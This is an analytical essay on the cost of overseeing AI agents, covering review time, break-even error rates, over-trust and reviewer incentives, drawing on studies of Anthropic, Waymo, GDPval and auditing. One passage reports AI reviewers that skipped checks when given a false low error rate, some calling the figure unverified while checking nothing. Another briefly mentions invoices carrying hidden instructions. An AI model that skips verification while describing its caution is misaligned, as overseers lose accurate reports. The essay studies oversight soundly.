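| 10 | 98% | 16.7 minutes | 4.9 |

If six agents took turns perfectly in making requests, five would be running at any moment. When requests come at random, only four are running, even though the person is idle 19% of the time. This is because requests bunch together, and the quiet spells between them don't make up for the time agents spend waiting.

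Adding four more agents hardly helps. A person who needs four minutes per request can restart 15 agents an hour. Each then runs for 20 minutes, so an average of at most five can be running at once. Ten agents come close to that limit, but the person gets almost no rest and each request waits about 17 minutes.

A more cautious version of fan-out therefore adds waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

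With an average wait of 5.7 minutes, the figure for the example falls from 6 to about 3. Whether a company should use the cautious version depends on how much harm a delay would do. A coding agent can sit idle for 15 minutes with little harm, but an invoice due that afternoon may incur a late fee.

Even the queueing model underestimates waits if requests share a cause. When a supplier changes its invoice layout, the agent might hold ten invoices within a minute. At three minutes each, the clerk would reach the last one after 27 minutes, and any later requests would wait behind them.

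### Six agent hours for every employee hour

These calculations can be compared with practice at Anthropic, which studied its own workforce. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

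The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours differs from the fan-out of 6 in the example because Wilmers and colleagues included the hours of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. An employee who gives one agent a task that it splits between five subagents could therefore generate several agent hours per hour while dealing with only one agent. The researchers also assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week, so anyone who works longer makes the ratio look higher than it is.

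The time agents spent waiting is more informative. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of their session time. If each run takes 20 minutes and each interaction takes four, a fully occupied person would need about 25 agents to cause that much waiting. Some employees may have that many, but more likely, people often leave a session open while they do something else.

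An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem, because staff time usually costs far more than an agent's waiting time. It can make sense to keep more sessions open than anyone can attend to promptly. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Output rose despite the waiting, with engineers making 5.1 times as many code commits each as in December 2025. Still, the waiting is good evidence that adding agents would achieve little unless they needed less attention, which is why Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck.

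Waiting matters more when an agent has an urgent question. One engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they have a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the person has to open them all to find the urgent one, which adds to the interaction time of every agent.

### Reading less and managing more

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results for several departments: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The finance figure is more than a normal working week, and the engineering figure is more than two calendar weeks.

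An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading could get through less than a tenth of this, so the employee who started these agents must leave most of their output unread. Few people would need to read all of it, since it includes code that tests can check and drafts that nobody uses.

Some evidence suggests that this has not led to more repair work. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same people wrote by hand in the same month and part of the project. They found no difference in how much of each was later deleted or reversed. However, employees may give agents the easier work, and undiscovered flaws don't show up in either measure. Code is also easier to test than most kinds of office work, so the result is weak evidence about the 43 hours of unread output in finance and accounting.

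Much of the employees' effort has gone into arranging the agents' work instead. The share of interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. Meta-work includes monitoring agents, writing instructions for them, and planning and reviewing their work. Some employees have set up an agent to sort the requests that other agents make. This fits Shi and DiFranzo's argument well, because people do most meta-work before or around the task instead of checking each step.

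The 22% is a share of sessions, so it does not measure how much of their working time employees spend managing agents. An automated classifier produced the figure from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, but the company had grown very quickly, which tends to increase meetings with or without agents. Anthropic sells the agents it studied and has not published the underlying data.

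### How many cars per remote assistant

Driverless taxis give a rough idea of how many agents one person can supervise when the agents seldom need help. Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including idle time.

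The assistants can cover so many cars partly because they don't watch them. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that they give advice when a car requests it, which the car can reject. This is closer to exception review than to live monitoring, so it also misses errors a car makes with high confidence, because those don't trigger a request.

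Waymo's rival Cruise seems to have needed far more people per car. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, cites a *New York Times* investigation that reported 1.5 workers per car, with a worker stepping in every few kilometres. Taken at face value, these figures mean Cruise used more than 60 times as many people per vehicle as Waymo does. But the 1.5 may include staff who never gave remote assistance, whereas Waymo's 70 excludes the depot workers who clean, update and recover its cars. Some of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles are also off the road at any moment, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 active ones. Better comparisons are hard because companies disclose little. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated remote assistance across the industry and found a "stunning lack of transparency" and large differences in safety practices.

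Many cars can also need help at the same time. Guillaud describes robotaxis jamming traffic in San Francisco during a blackout in December and again on 4 July, when fireworks confused them and some ran out of battery in the congestion. If a tenth of Waymo's fleet requested help in the same minute, each of the 70 assistants would have four or five cars to handle at once.

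## When checking costs more than the labour saved

Waymo's remote assistants spend less than two minutes per ride, a small fraction of the time a taxi driver would need. Most office agents save a smaller share of the labour, because somebody may have to read everything they produce. An agent breaks even when the full cost of using and overseeing it equals the cost of doing the task without it. If it needs more oversight than that, it wastes staff time, even if it works quickly.

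### Review, then redo

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, built from real professional work in 44 occupations, offers a simple way to calculate this point. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to AI models and experienced professionals, and other experts compared the results without being told which was which. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate how much time a professional would save by letting a model try first.

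In their workflow, the model writes a draft in *M* minutes and the professional reviews it in *R* minutes. If the draft is good enough, the professional uses it. If not, they discard it and do the whole task themselves in *H* minutes. When a share *w* of drafts is good enough, the expected time per task is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

On a public subset of 220 tasks, professionals estimated that they needed 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a task. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. If a professional reviews each GPT-5 draft and does the task themselves in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as before. GPT-5 on its own was about 90 times as fast as a professional, but reviewing its drafts and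 redoing the failed ones takes up nearly all of the time saved.

The workflow breaks even when the expected time equals *H*, which happens when

*w* = (*M* + *R*) / *H*

For GPT-5, the break-even share is 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. Professionals who accept a smaller share of its drafts would finish sooner by doing the work themselves. The break-even share for money is lower, about 24%, because review makes up a smaller part of the cost than of the time.

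Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough:

| Model | Share of drafts accepted | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A speed below 1 means the professional is slower with the model than without it. Repeated tries take (*M* + *R*) / *w* minutes on average, so they have the same break-even share as a single try, but they save more time above that share and lose more below it. A professional using GPT-4o would review eight drafts on average and spend almost 15 hours on a task that takes less than seven hours by hand.

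Even perfect drafts would make the professional at most 3.6 times as fast, because 404 / 113.5 = 3.56. If the model also worked instantly, the limit would rise only to 3.7. The professional could exceed that only by reviewing faster or leaving some drafts unreviewed.

### What a failed draft is worth

The figure of 1.12 depends heavily on the assumption that professionals throw away every failed draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) drops this assumption and places GPT-5's actual speed in this workflow between 1.12 and 3.56, the ceiling it would reach if failed drafts took no time to fix.

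It is probably above the bottom of that range. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a professional's work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings the new expert preferred GPT-5's draft. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If fixing a failed draft takes half as long as starting again, the expected time drops to 237 minutes and the speed-up rises to 1.7. The model would then save time even if every draft failed, since review and repair together would take 316 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model.

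Other omissions make GPT-5 look better than it would be in practice. GDPval's prompts contain all the context that the task requires, which somebody would normally have to write down. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, so a professional who spends 44 minutes writing the instructions saves no time overall. Shorter instructions would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length.

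The calculation also leaves out time for reviewing a professional's own work, although many firms would review it. If that also took 109 minutes, GPT-5's speed would be 1.20 instead of 1.12. The 109 minutes is a rough estimate, since it comes from graders comparing deliverables on a question they had not seen before. Someone who reviews the same kind of document every week would probably be quicker.

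### What newer models change

Models have improved a lot since 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's work was at least as good as the professional's in 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These shares include ties, which the 39% for GPT-5 left out, so the improvement over GPT-5 is smaller than it looks. But a professional would presumably accept a draft as good as their own, so counting ties gives a better estimate of *w*.

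With *w* at 84.9% and the old drafting and review times, the expected time is about 174 minutes, a speedup of 2.3. Better drafts reduce the time spent redoing failed ones from 246 minutes with GPT-5 to 61, so review, at 109 minutes, now takes longer than redoing. OpenAI gives no new review times, so the 2.3 is only a rough estimate.

Similar figures are missing for later models. OpenAI's release page *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't list how often the model won or tied against professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, has adapted GDPval to rank models against each other with Elo scores, as in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. These scores don't show how often a professional would accept either model's work.

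A more direct approach is to time people on the whole task when they use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used records of experts doing the 220 GDPval tasks with and without AI. Those with AI used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and their times included prompting, waiting, review and correction. They took about 23% less time on average, weighted by the size of each occupation and sector.

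This is well below 2.3, but the two figures measure different things. Different people worked with and without AI, so some of the gap between the two groups may not be due to the tools. The experts with AI may also have used some of the time they saved to improve their work. An AI judge compared both groups' work with the output of a third model, GLM 5.2, and found that the model matched or beat the experts with AI only about half as often as it did the experts without AI.

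The closest evidence to the invoice example comes from auditing. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors document tests such as tracing a recorded sale to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping record. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, passed every scored check in 69% of its attempts, but did so in all eight attempts on only 44% of the workpapers. It took about 11 minutes per workpaper, while auditors estimated they would need two to 12 hours.

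The auditors' estimates exclude review and correction, so the time saved is unknown. The GDPval formula can still give a limit on review time. If a workpaper takes two hours by hand and each failure means a full redo, the agent saves time only if review takes less than 72 minutes. Huang and colleagues found that the agents' writing made review harder because it described at length how they had reached an answer but was less clear about what the evidence showed.

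The agent satisfied 96% of the scored checks. Each workpaper had about ten checks, and a failed workpaper typically failed only one or two of them. An auditor could probably correct these errors quickly but would first have to find them.

A second AI system can find and correct some of the errors. When Huang and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 completed workpapers to review and correct, the share that passed every check rose from 29% to 62%. An auditor would still have to find the errors in the other 38%, without knowing which workpapers they were in.

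### How long to check

The GDPval formula assumes that a review takes a fixed time and always identifies a bad draft. In practice, reviewers can choose how long to look, and a longer look finds more errors. Lijo calculates the best length from four quantities:

- *q*, the agent's error rate
- *k*, the average time it takes to find an error that is there
- *r*, the cost of repairing an error that the reviewer finds
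- *c*, the cost of dealing with an error that escapes

All the costs are in minutes of staff time, so the company must convert any money it loses into minutes. If staff time costs $36 an hour, an unrecovered loss of $123 counts as 205 minutes.

Lijo assumes that the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*k*)

If *k* is two minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in two minutes, 86% in four and 95% in six, with fewer new errors found in each further minute. Lijo took this formula from search theory, where Koopman used it in work for the US Navy in the 1940s. The formula describes a searcher who looks steadily without knowing where the target is.

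After *t* minutes, the chance that an invoice still contains an undiscovered error is *q* × *e*^(−*t*/*k*). Multiplying this by 1/*k* gives the chance per minute of finding it, and finding it saves *c* − *r* minutes. Another minute of checking pays for itself as long as

*q* × *e*^(−*t*/*k*) × (*c* − *r*) / *k* > 1

At the start of the check *t* is zero, so checking is worth starting only if the error rate is higher than

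*q*₀ = *k* / (*c* − *r*)

This is the break-even error rate. If the agent makes errors more often than this, the best checking time is

*t* = *k* × ln(*q* / *q*₀)

### Routine and complex invoices

Suppose the invoice agent gets 4% of invoices wrong and each error takes five minutes to fix. On a routine invoice, the clerk needs two minutes on average to find an error, and an uncaught error takes up 205 minutes. On a complex invoice, with several deliveries and part-payments, she needs ten minutes to find an error, and an uncaught error takes up 1,005 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

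The break-even error rate is 1% in both cases, because 2 / 200 and 10 / 1,000 are the same. The best checking times are very different:

| Minutes per invoice | Routine | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| Total expected cost with that check | 5.0 | 24.1 |
| Total expected cost with no check | 8.2 | 40.2 |
| Processing by hand | 12 | 12 |

The totals include repairs and the later cost of undetected errors. They leave out the cost of setting up the agent and keeping its records, which would add a little to both of the agent's totals.

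On a routine invoice, the agent saves about seven minutes even after the company pays for the errors the check misses. The best check takes about three minutes and catches 30 of 40 errors, as in the earlier example. On a complex invoice, checking alone takes longer than doing the job by hand, and skipping the check would be even worse, so the clerk should process it herself.

If 100 of the company's 1,000 invoices are complex, using the agent for every invoice takes 115 hours. Giving the complex ones to the clerk reduces this to 95 hours, compared with 200 for doing everything by hand. The company must be able to sort the invoices quickly, perhaps by the number of deliveries on the purchase order.

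The result for complex invoices depends on the 12-minute figure. If these invoices took the clerk more than 24 minutes by hand, which is quite possible, the agent would be worth using. The company could also try to improve the agent or make its work easier to check. The agent would break even on complex invoices if its error rate fell from 4% to about 1.2%, or if the average time to find an error fell from ten minutes to about 3.4. Putting the relevant delivery notes next to each invoice might cut the search time that much without any change to the agent.

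Easier checking also reduces the number of undetected errors. In Lijo's calculation, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time always lets through errors at the break-even rate. For routine invoices that is ten errors in 1,000, whether the agent makes 20 errors or 80. A more reliable agent shortens the check but does not reduce the number of undetected errors, until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Reducing *k* lowers the break-even rate. If *k* for complex invoices fell to 3.4 minutes, the clerk would let through between three and four errors in 1,000 instead of ten.

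The checking time saved by better agents also depends on the ratio of error rates, not the difference between them. Cutting the error rate on complex invoices from 40% to 20% saves about seven minutes of checking per invoice, and so does cutting it from 4% to 2%.

### The break-even cost of an escaped error

A company often doesn't know what an escaped error costs. Lijo suggests calculating how expensive it would have to be to cancel out the benefit of the agent:

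break-even cost = time saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

With the agent, a routine invoice takes the clerk 2.9 minutes including repairs, which saves her 9.1 minutes. If she makes no mistakes by hand, the agent adds one escaped error per 100 invoices. The break-even loss per escaped error is therefore 9.1 / 0.01, or about 910 minutes (15 hours). A manager who doesn't know whether an escaped error loses two hours or six can still conclude that the agent is worth using for routine invoices. Complex invoices have no break-even point, because the agent is both slower and less accurate than the clerk.

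The same calculation can make a fast tool look much less attractive. Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per 100, so it saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than 47 minutes on average to put right. Few wrong answers given to a client would take so little time to fix. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones also handle some tasks badly.

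The GDPval results need a similar correction, because the calculation omits mistakes that get past the reviewer. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these could be disproportionately expensive. After counting the time to redo rejected work in full, GPT-5 saved 44 minutes per task. If one task in 200 let through a serious mistake that a professional would not have made, the saving would disappear once each such mistake caused losses equal to the value of 147 hours of work. A misleading slide is unlikely to do that much damage, but a wrong diagnosis or a bad contract could easily do more.

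Some uses of AI make work slower but more accurate, and they are worthwhile only if the time lost to each escaped error exceeds the break-even figure. Suppose the clerk processes invoices by hand and then spends one extra minute per invoice on warnings from the agent. If this prevents eight escaped errors per 1,000 invoices, the break-even figure is 1 / 0.008, or 125 minutes. At 205 minutes per escaped error, the extra minute is worthwhile.

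### Why over-trust looks efficient

A clerk who overestimates the agent will check too little. She will also appear more productive, because the time she saves shows up immediately and the errors come to light later. The table applies Lijo's formulas to 1,000 routine invoices. The true error rate is always 4%, but the clerk's belief about it varies:

| Error rate the clerk believes | Checking time per invoice | Escaped errors | Clerk's hours | Later hours spent on escaped errors | Total hours |
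|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.2 minutes | 5 | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| 4% (correct) | 2.8 minutes | 10 | 49 | 34 | 83 |
| 2% | 1.4 minutes | 20 | 25 | 68 | 93 |
| 1% | None | 40 | 0 | 137 | 137 |

A clerk who believes the error rate is 2% finishes 24 hours sooner than one who knows the true rate, but the company spends an extra 34 hours dealing with errors.

Excessive suspicion also wastes time, but less of it. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of two costs the company about six hours, while underestimating it by the same factor costs ten. The gap widens as the mistake grows. If the clerk underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still does some checking, the loss per invoice is

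*k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

For *m* = 10 this is 6.7*k*, whereas overestimating by a factor of ten costs only 1.4*k*. A company that is unsure how reliable its agent is should therefore lean towards more checking.

### Errors the formula handles badly

The exact checking times depend on several assumptions that real invoices may not meet. One is that the company knows the error rate. In the earlier audit, two errors in a sample of 50 were compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. For routine invoices, the best checking time would be zero at the bottom of that range and over five minutes at the top. A company with a new agent can use the formula to compare options, but not to choose between two and three minutes of checking.

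Lijo also assumes that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any error. But the clerk can't detect some errors from the documents available, such as those caused by a delivery note that the warehouse filled in wrongly. If a fifth of the agent's errors are like this, the best check for routine invoices shortens to 2.3 minutes, because the clerk can find fewer errors, and escaped errors rise from ten to 18 per 1,000. The company would do better to fix its delivery records than to have the clerk check more.

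Even when people can find every error, they may not do so at the steady pace Lijo assumes. They may spot most errors at a glance, or need several minutes before anything looks wrong. When Lijo tried two such patterns, the formula for the best checking time no longer held, but the finding about over-trust did. In all 12 comparisons, an over-trusting reviewer was at least as fast as a well-informed one and let through at least as many errors.

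Another assumption is that each draft contains at most one error that matters. This is reasonable for a simple invoice but not for a workpaper or a long report, where finding one mistake is a good reason to look for more. Errors on different invoices can also share a cause, such as one supplier's new layout, and finding the first one is then worth far more than *c* − *r*, so the company could thoroughly check a few invoices from each supplier and spend less time on the rest.

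The comparison so far has also left out the clerk's own errors, which favours doing the job by hand. If she gets 1.2% of complex invoices wrong, the total for each one is 12 minutes plus 1.2% of 1,005 minutes, or about 24 minutes. This equals the agent's total, so the comparison would no longer favour giving her all the complex invoices. Before ruling out the agent, the company should audit a sample of hand-processed invoices in the same way as the agent's.

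### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of this reasoning in an experiment with AI reviewers. It had no human participants, so it does not show how a clerk would behave.

The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes and save time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

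When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none or all nine of the figures. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. Lijo found that a single lookup would have been slightly better than either extreme at low error rates, because it caught about a third of the planted errors.

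Lijo then tested over-trust with 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no errors through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Using the time values in the instructions, these reviewers saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused a later loss of 135 minutes.

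The reviewers missed the errors because they did not check. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing the wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. Warning the reviewers to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described it as unverified but checked nothing. A company that uses AI to check other AI systems may do better to leave claims about reliability out of the reviewer's instructions. Lijo cites research by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information restored an AI code reviewer's ability to find flaws, but warnings did not.

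These results are good evidence that a false error rate can mislead this reviewer, but weaker evidence for the formula. The instructions gave all the costs, so the reviewer only had to do the arithmetic. Nine lookups were also enough to catch every planted error, whereas the formula assumes that some errors always remain. For the same reason, the experiment could not properly test the claim that better agents leave the number of escaped errors unchanged. People may follow the formula less closely, because they have to guess the costs and can get tired or bored.

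Lijo also compared two ways of producing a brief when no errors were planted. In one, the cheaper model Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a draft and Sonnet reviewed it. In the other, Sonnet wrote the brief alone. Both methods produced briefs without errors for all 20 sets of filings, but drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone and took 3.2 times as long. The reviewer looked up every figure in the 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Lijo could tell that this checking was unnecessary only because an automatic audit of 140 of Haiku's briefs had found no errors.

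## Why more reliable agents can weaken the incentive to check

In Lijo's last test, the AI reviewer looked up all 180 figures in 20 briefs and found nothing to correct. A person who did this for weeks would start to wonder why they bothered, especially if skipping the check made no visible difference. As agents improve, more reviewers will be in this position.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. Their argument runs as follows:

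1. Checking takes effort, which a reviewer would rather save.
2. An employer can see failures more easily than effort, so it ties the reviewer's pay to failures.
3. As the agent improves, a reviewer who skips the check gets away with it more often.
4. The employer must therefore put more money at stake to make checking worth the reviewer's while.

### The price of a careful check

Suppose a check costs a reviewer $5 in effort and finds any error that is there. She receives a payment *R* for each invoice, but loses it if a failure surfaces. If she checks, she is left with *R* − 5. If she skips the check, she loses the payment only when the agent has made an error, which happens with probability *p*, so she can expect (1 − *p*) × *R*. Checking is worthwhile for her when

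*R* ≥ 5 / *p*

At an error rate of 10%, the payment must be at least $50. At 1%, it must be at least $500, although the check takes the same effort. If only half of failures surface, both figures double.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. Their reviewer can choose any level of effort, and each extra bit of effort is more burdensome and finds less. If the employer pays a fixed amount per correct item, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort still rises at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because a spot check on an unreviewed invoice will usually show that the agent got it right. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a separate model. A better machine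 makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises what the employer has to pay.

Whether the company should pay depends on what it loses without the check. If each uncaught error costs $2,000, the choice looks like this:

| Agent's error rate | Payment needed per invoice | Expected loss per invoice without checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $200 | Pay for checks |
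| 5% | $100 | $100 | Either |
| 2.5% | $200 | $50 | Skip the checks |
| 1% | $500 | $20 | Skip the checks |

Improving the agent from 10% to 5% errors doubles the company's cost per invoice, from $50 to $100. The cost falls back to $50 only when the error rate reaches 2.5%. At 1%, the agent is clearly better value than at 10%, but the company still cannot buy, at a sensible price, the $5 of effort that would prevent $20 of losses.

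A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational company might respond. It can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In the table, a company with an agent that fails 10% of the time would turn down one that fails 5% of the time, even if it were free.

### Ways round the payment problem

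The payment has to be large partly because the reviewer can't lose more than she receives. If the company could fine her $500 for each failure, a reviewer who caught everything would never pay a fine, and the company would only have to pay her $5 for her effort. But few clerks would accept such a contract, and real reviewers miss errors even when they try.

The company can also judge many invoices together. With 1,000 invoices a month and an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who checks nothing is almost certain to let at least one error through. A monthly bonus of just over $5,000, which she loses if any error gets through, is enough to make her check every invoice. This works out to about $5 per invoice instead of $500. The company would need to make some allowance for a reviewer who sometimes misses errors, but for an agent that makes 10 or 40 errors a month, the paradox is much weaker than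 under the single-invoice formula.

The problem returns when errors become so rare that most months contain none. At one error in 10,000 invoices, a reviewer who checks nothing has a 90% chance of a clean month, and the bonus would have to exceed $52,000 to make checking worthwhile. Yin and colleagues prove that no pay rule based only on accuracy can avoid this problem indefinitely as errors become rarer, although a well-designed rule may slow the rise in the required bonus.

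Making the check easier helps too, because halving the effort halves the payment. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that speeds up inspection, including AI tools that help people audit other AI systems.

Another remedy is to use an agent whose errors are concentrated in predictable places. Suppose the invoice agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, and all of its errors are on the one invoice in ten that has a handwritten delivery note. Its error rate on those invoices is 10%, so the company can pay the reviewer $50 for each of them and leave the others unchecked. For 1,000 invoices, the per-invoice payments fall from $500,000 to $5,000. The company could not save this money if the errors were equally rare but scattered at random.

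An older idea is to leave the final decision with people. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which a firm may do this even when the AI would decide better, because authority gives people a reason to pay attention. If the AI is usually right and people often overrule it, the firm gives up many good decisions to keep them alert.

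### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a more direct solution. The company pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects, rather than using planted errors only to test her attention. If 5% of the invoices in the queue contain a planted error and the bonus is $100, she earns an average of $5 per invoice checked, which just covers her effort. That average is the same whether the agent's real error rate is 10% or 0.1%.

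In their model, the reviewer chooses the effort *e* at which

*ρ* × *μ*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *ρ* is the share of planted errors, *μ*(*b*) is how much she values the bonus, *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error, and *c*′(*e*) is how much of a burden that extra effort is to her. The formula does not include the agent's own error rate.

At every error rate in the table above, planted errors would let the company pay about $5 for a check and prevent at least $20 of losses, so they resolve the paradox in theory. Planted errors may also improve attention as well as motivation. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and planting errors makes errors less rare.

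But planted errors work only if the reviewer can't tell them from real ones. A company can plant only the kinds of errors it already knows about, such as duplicate invoices and wrong totals. A clerk who learns to look for those would collect her bonuses and might still miss the first invoice containing hidden instructions. Basing planted errors on real ones that reviewers missed earlier would help, but they would always lag behind new kinds of failure.

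Nobody has yet shown that people respond as the formula predicts. Yin and colleagues report that their method cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and about 70% on protein data, but they simulated the reviewers in these tests, using an assumed formula to set each reviewer's effort. They also assume that all reviewers are alike and that the company knows how effort affects accuracy.

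Planted errors also can't make an unnecessary check worthwhile. By Lijo's calculation, checking routine invoices costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below 1%, so the company then has no reason to restore clerks' incentive to check them.

### Do people check less when AI is better?

The best direct evidence comes from a field experiment in recruitment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate AI can be a worse partner by having 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Those with the worse AI were more alert and independent.

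This fits the paradox, but it doesn't show that incentives caused the difference, because recruiters who trusted the better AI or got bored would have behaved the same way. The practical problem is similar whichever explanation is right.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested whether bonuses can change this behaviour. Bonuses that took account of when human judgement was useful improved the combined performance of people and AI. They also made the work more mentally demanding, and participants completed fewer tasks. Some people relied less on the AI even where it was clearly better than they were. An employer that raises the reward for finding errors may therefore also find that more correct payments are rejected.

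However, less checking isn't always a failure. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited effort between projects and benefits when they succeed. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint results, because she spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. If she overestimates the AI's ability, she reduces her effort too much, and within some range of ability a better AI makes the results worse. If she underestimates it, the results still improve, but more slowly.

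Their worker has a stake in the outcome, but Bastani and Cachon's reviewer has one only if the employer pays for it. To benefit from a better agent, a company therefore needs reviewers who know how reliable the agent is and who lose something when it fails.

### When delegation suits only the worker

A worker may also decide whether to use the AI in the first place. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model both decisions. The worker chooses how often to delegate a task and how much effort *s* to put into verifying the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. In their main example, her chance of finding an error is

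1 − 1 / (1 + 2*αs*)

where *α* is her skill at verification.

Their default settings make the worker right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and counts 30% of the worker's effort as its own cost. The AI costs nothing to run. The table shows what happens if doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 points of effort:

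| Worker | Her best choice | Tasks done right | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one, before AI | By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Weak verifier (*α* = 0.1) | Delegate without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Strong verifier (*α* = 1) | Delegate and check | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Both workers gain from the AI, but the institution gains only from the strong verifier. The weak verifier falls below 6.4, the default standard for an acceptable worker, although she is no less able than before. Checking takes her more effort than it is worth to her, and delegating saves her 2.5 points of effort on every task. She is not biased or mistaken about the AI. If she had as much at stake as the institution, with 14 points to gain and 12 to lose, she would narrowly prefer to do the work by hand.

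Small differences in skill can also abruptly change how much a worker delegates. A quicker worker, who spends only 1 point of effort on a task by hand, does everything by hand if her verification skill is 0.34. If it is 0.36, she delegates everything and checks it. For the same checking effort, her chance of finding an error differs by only about one percentage point between the two skill levels. The jump occurs because, for a given amount of checking, each extra task she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount, so she does best by delegating either all of them or none.

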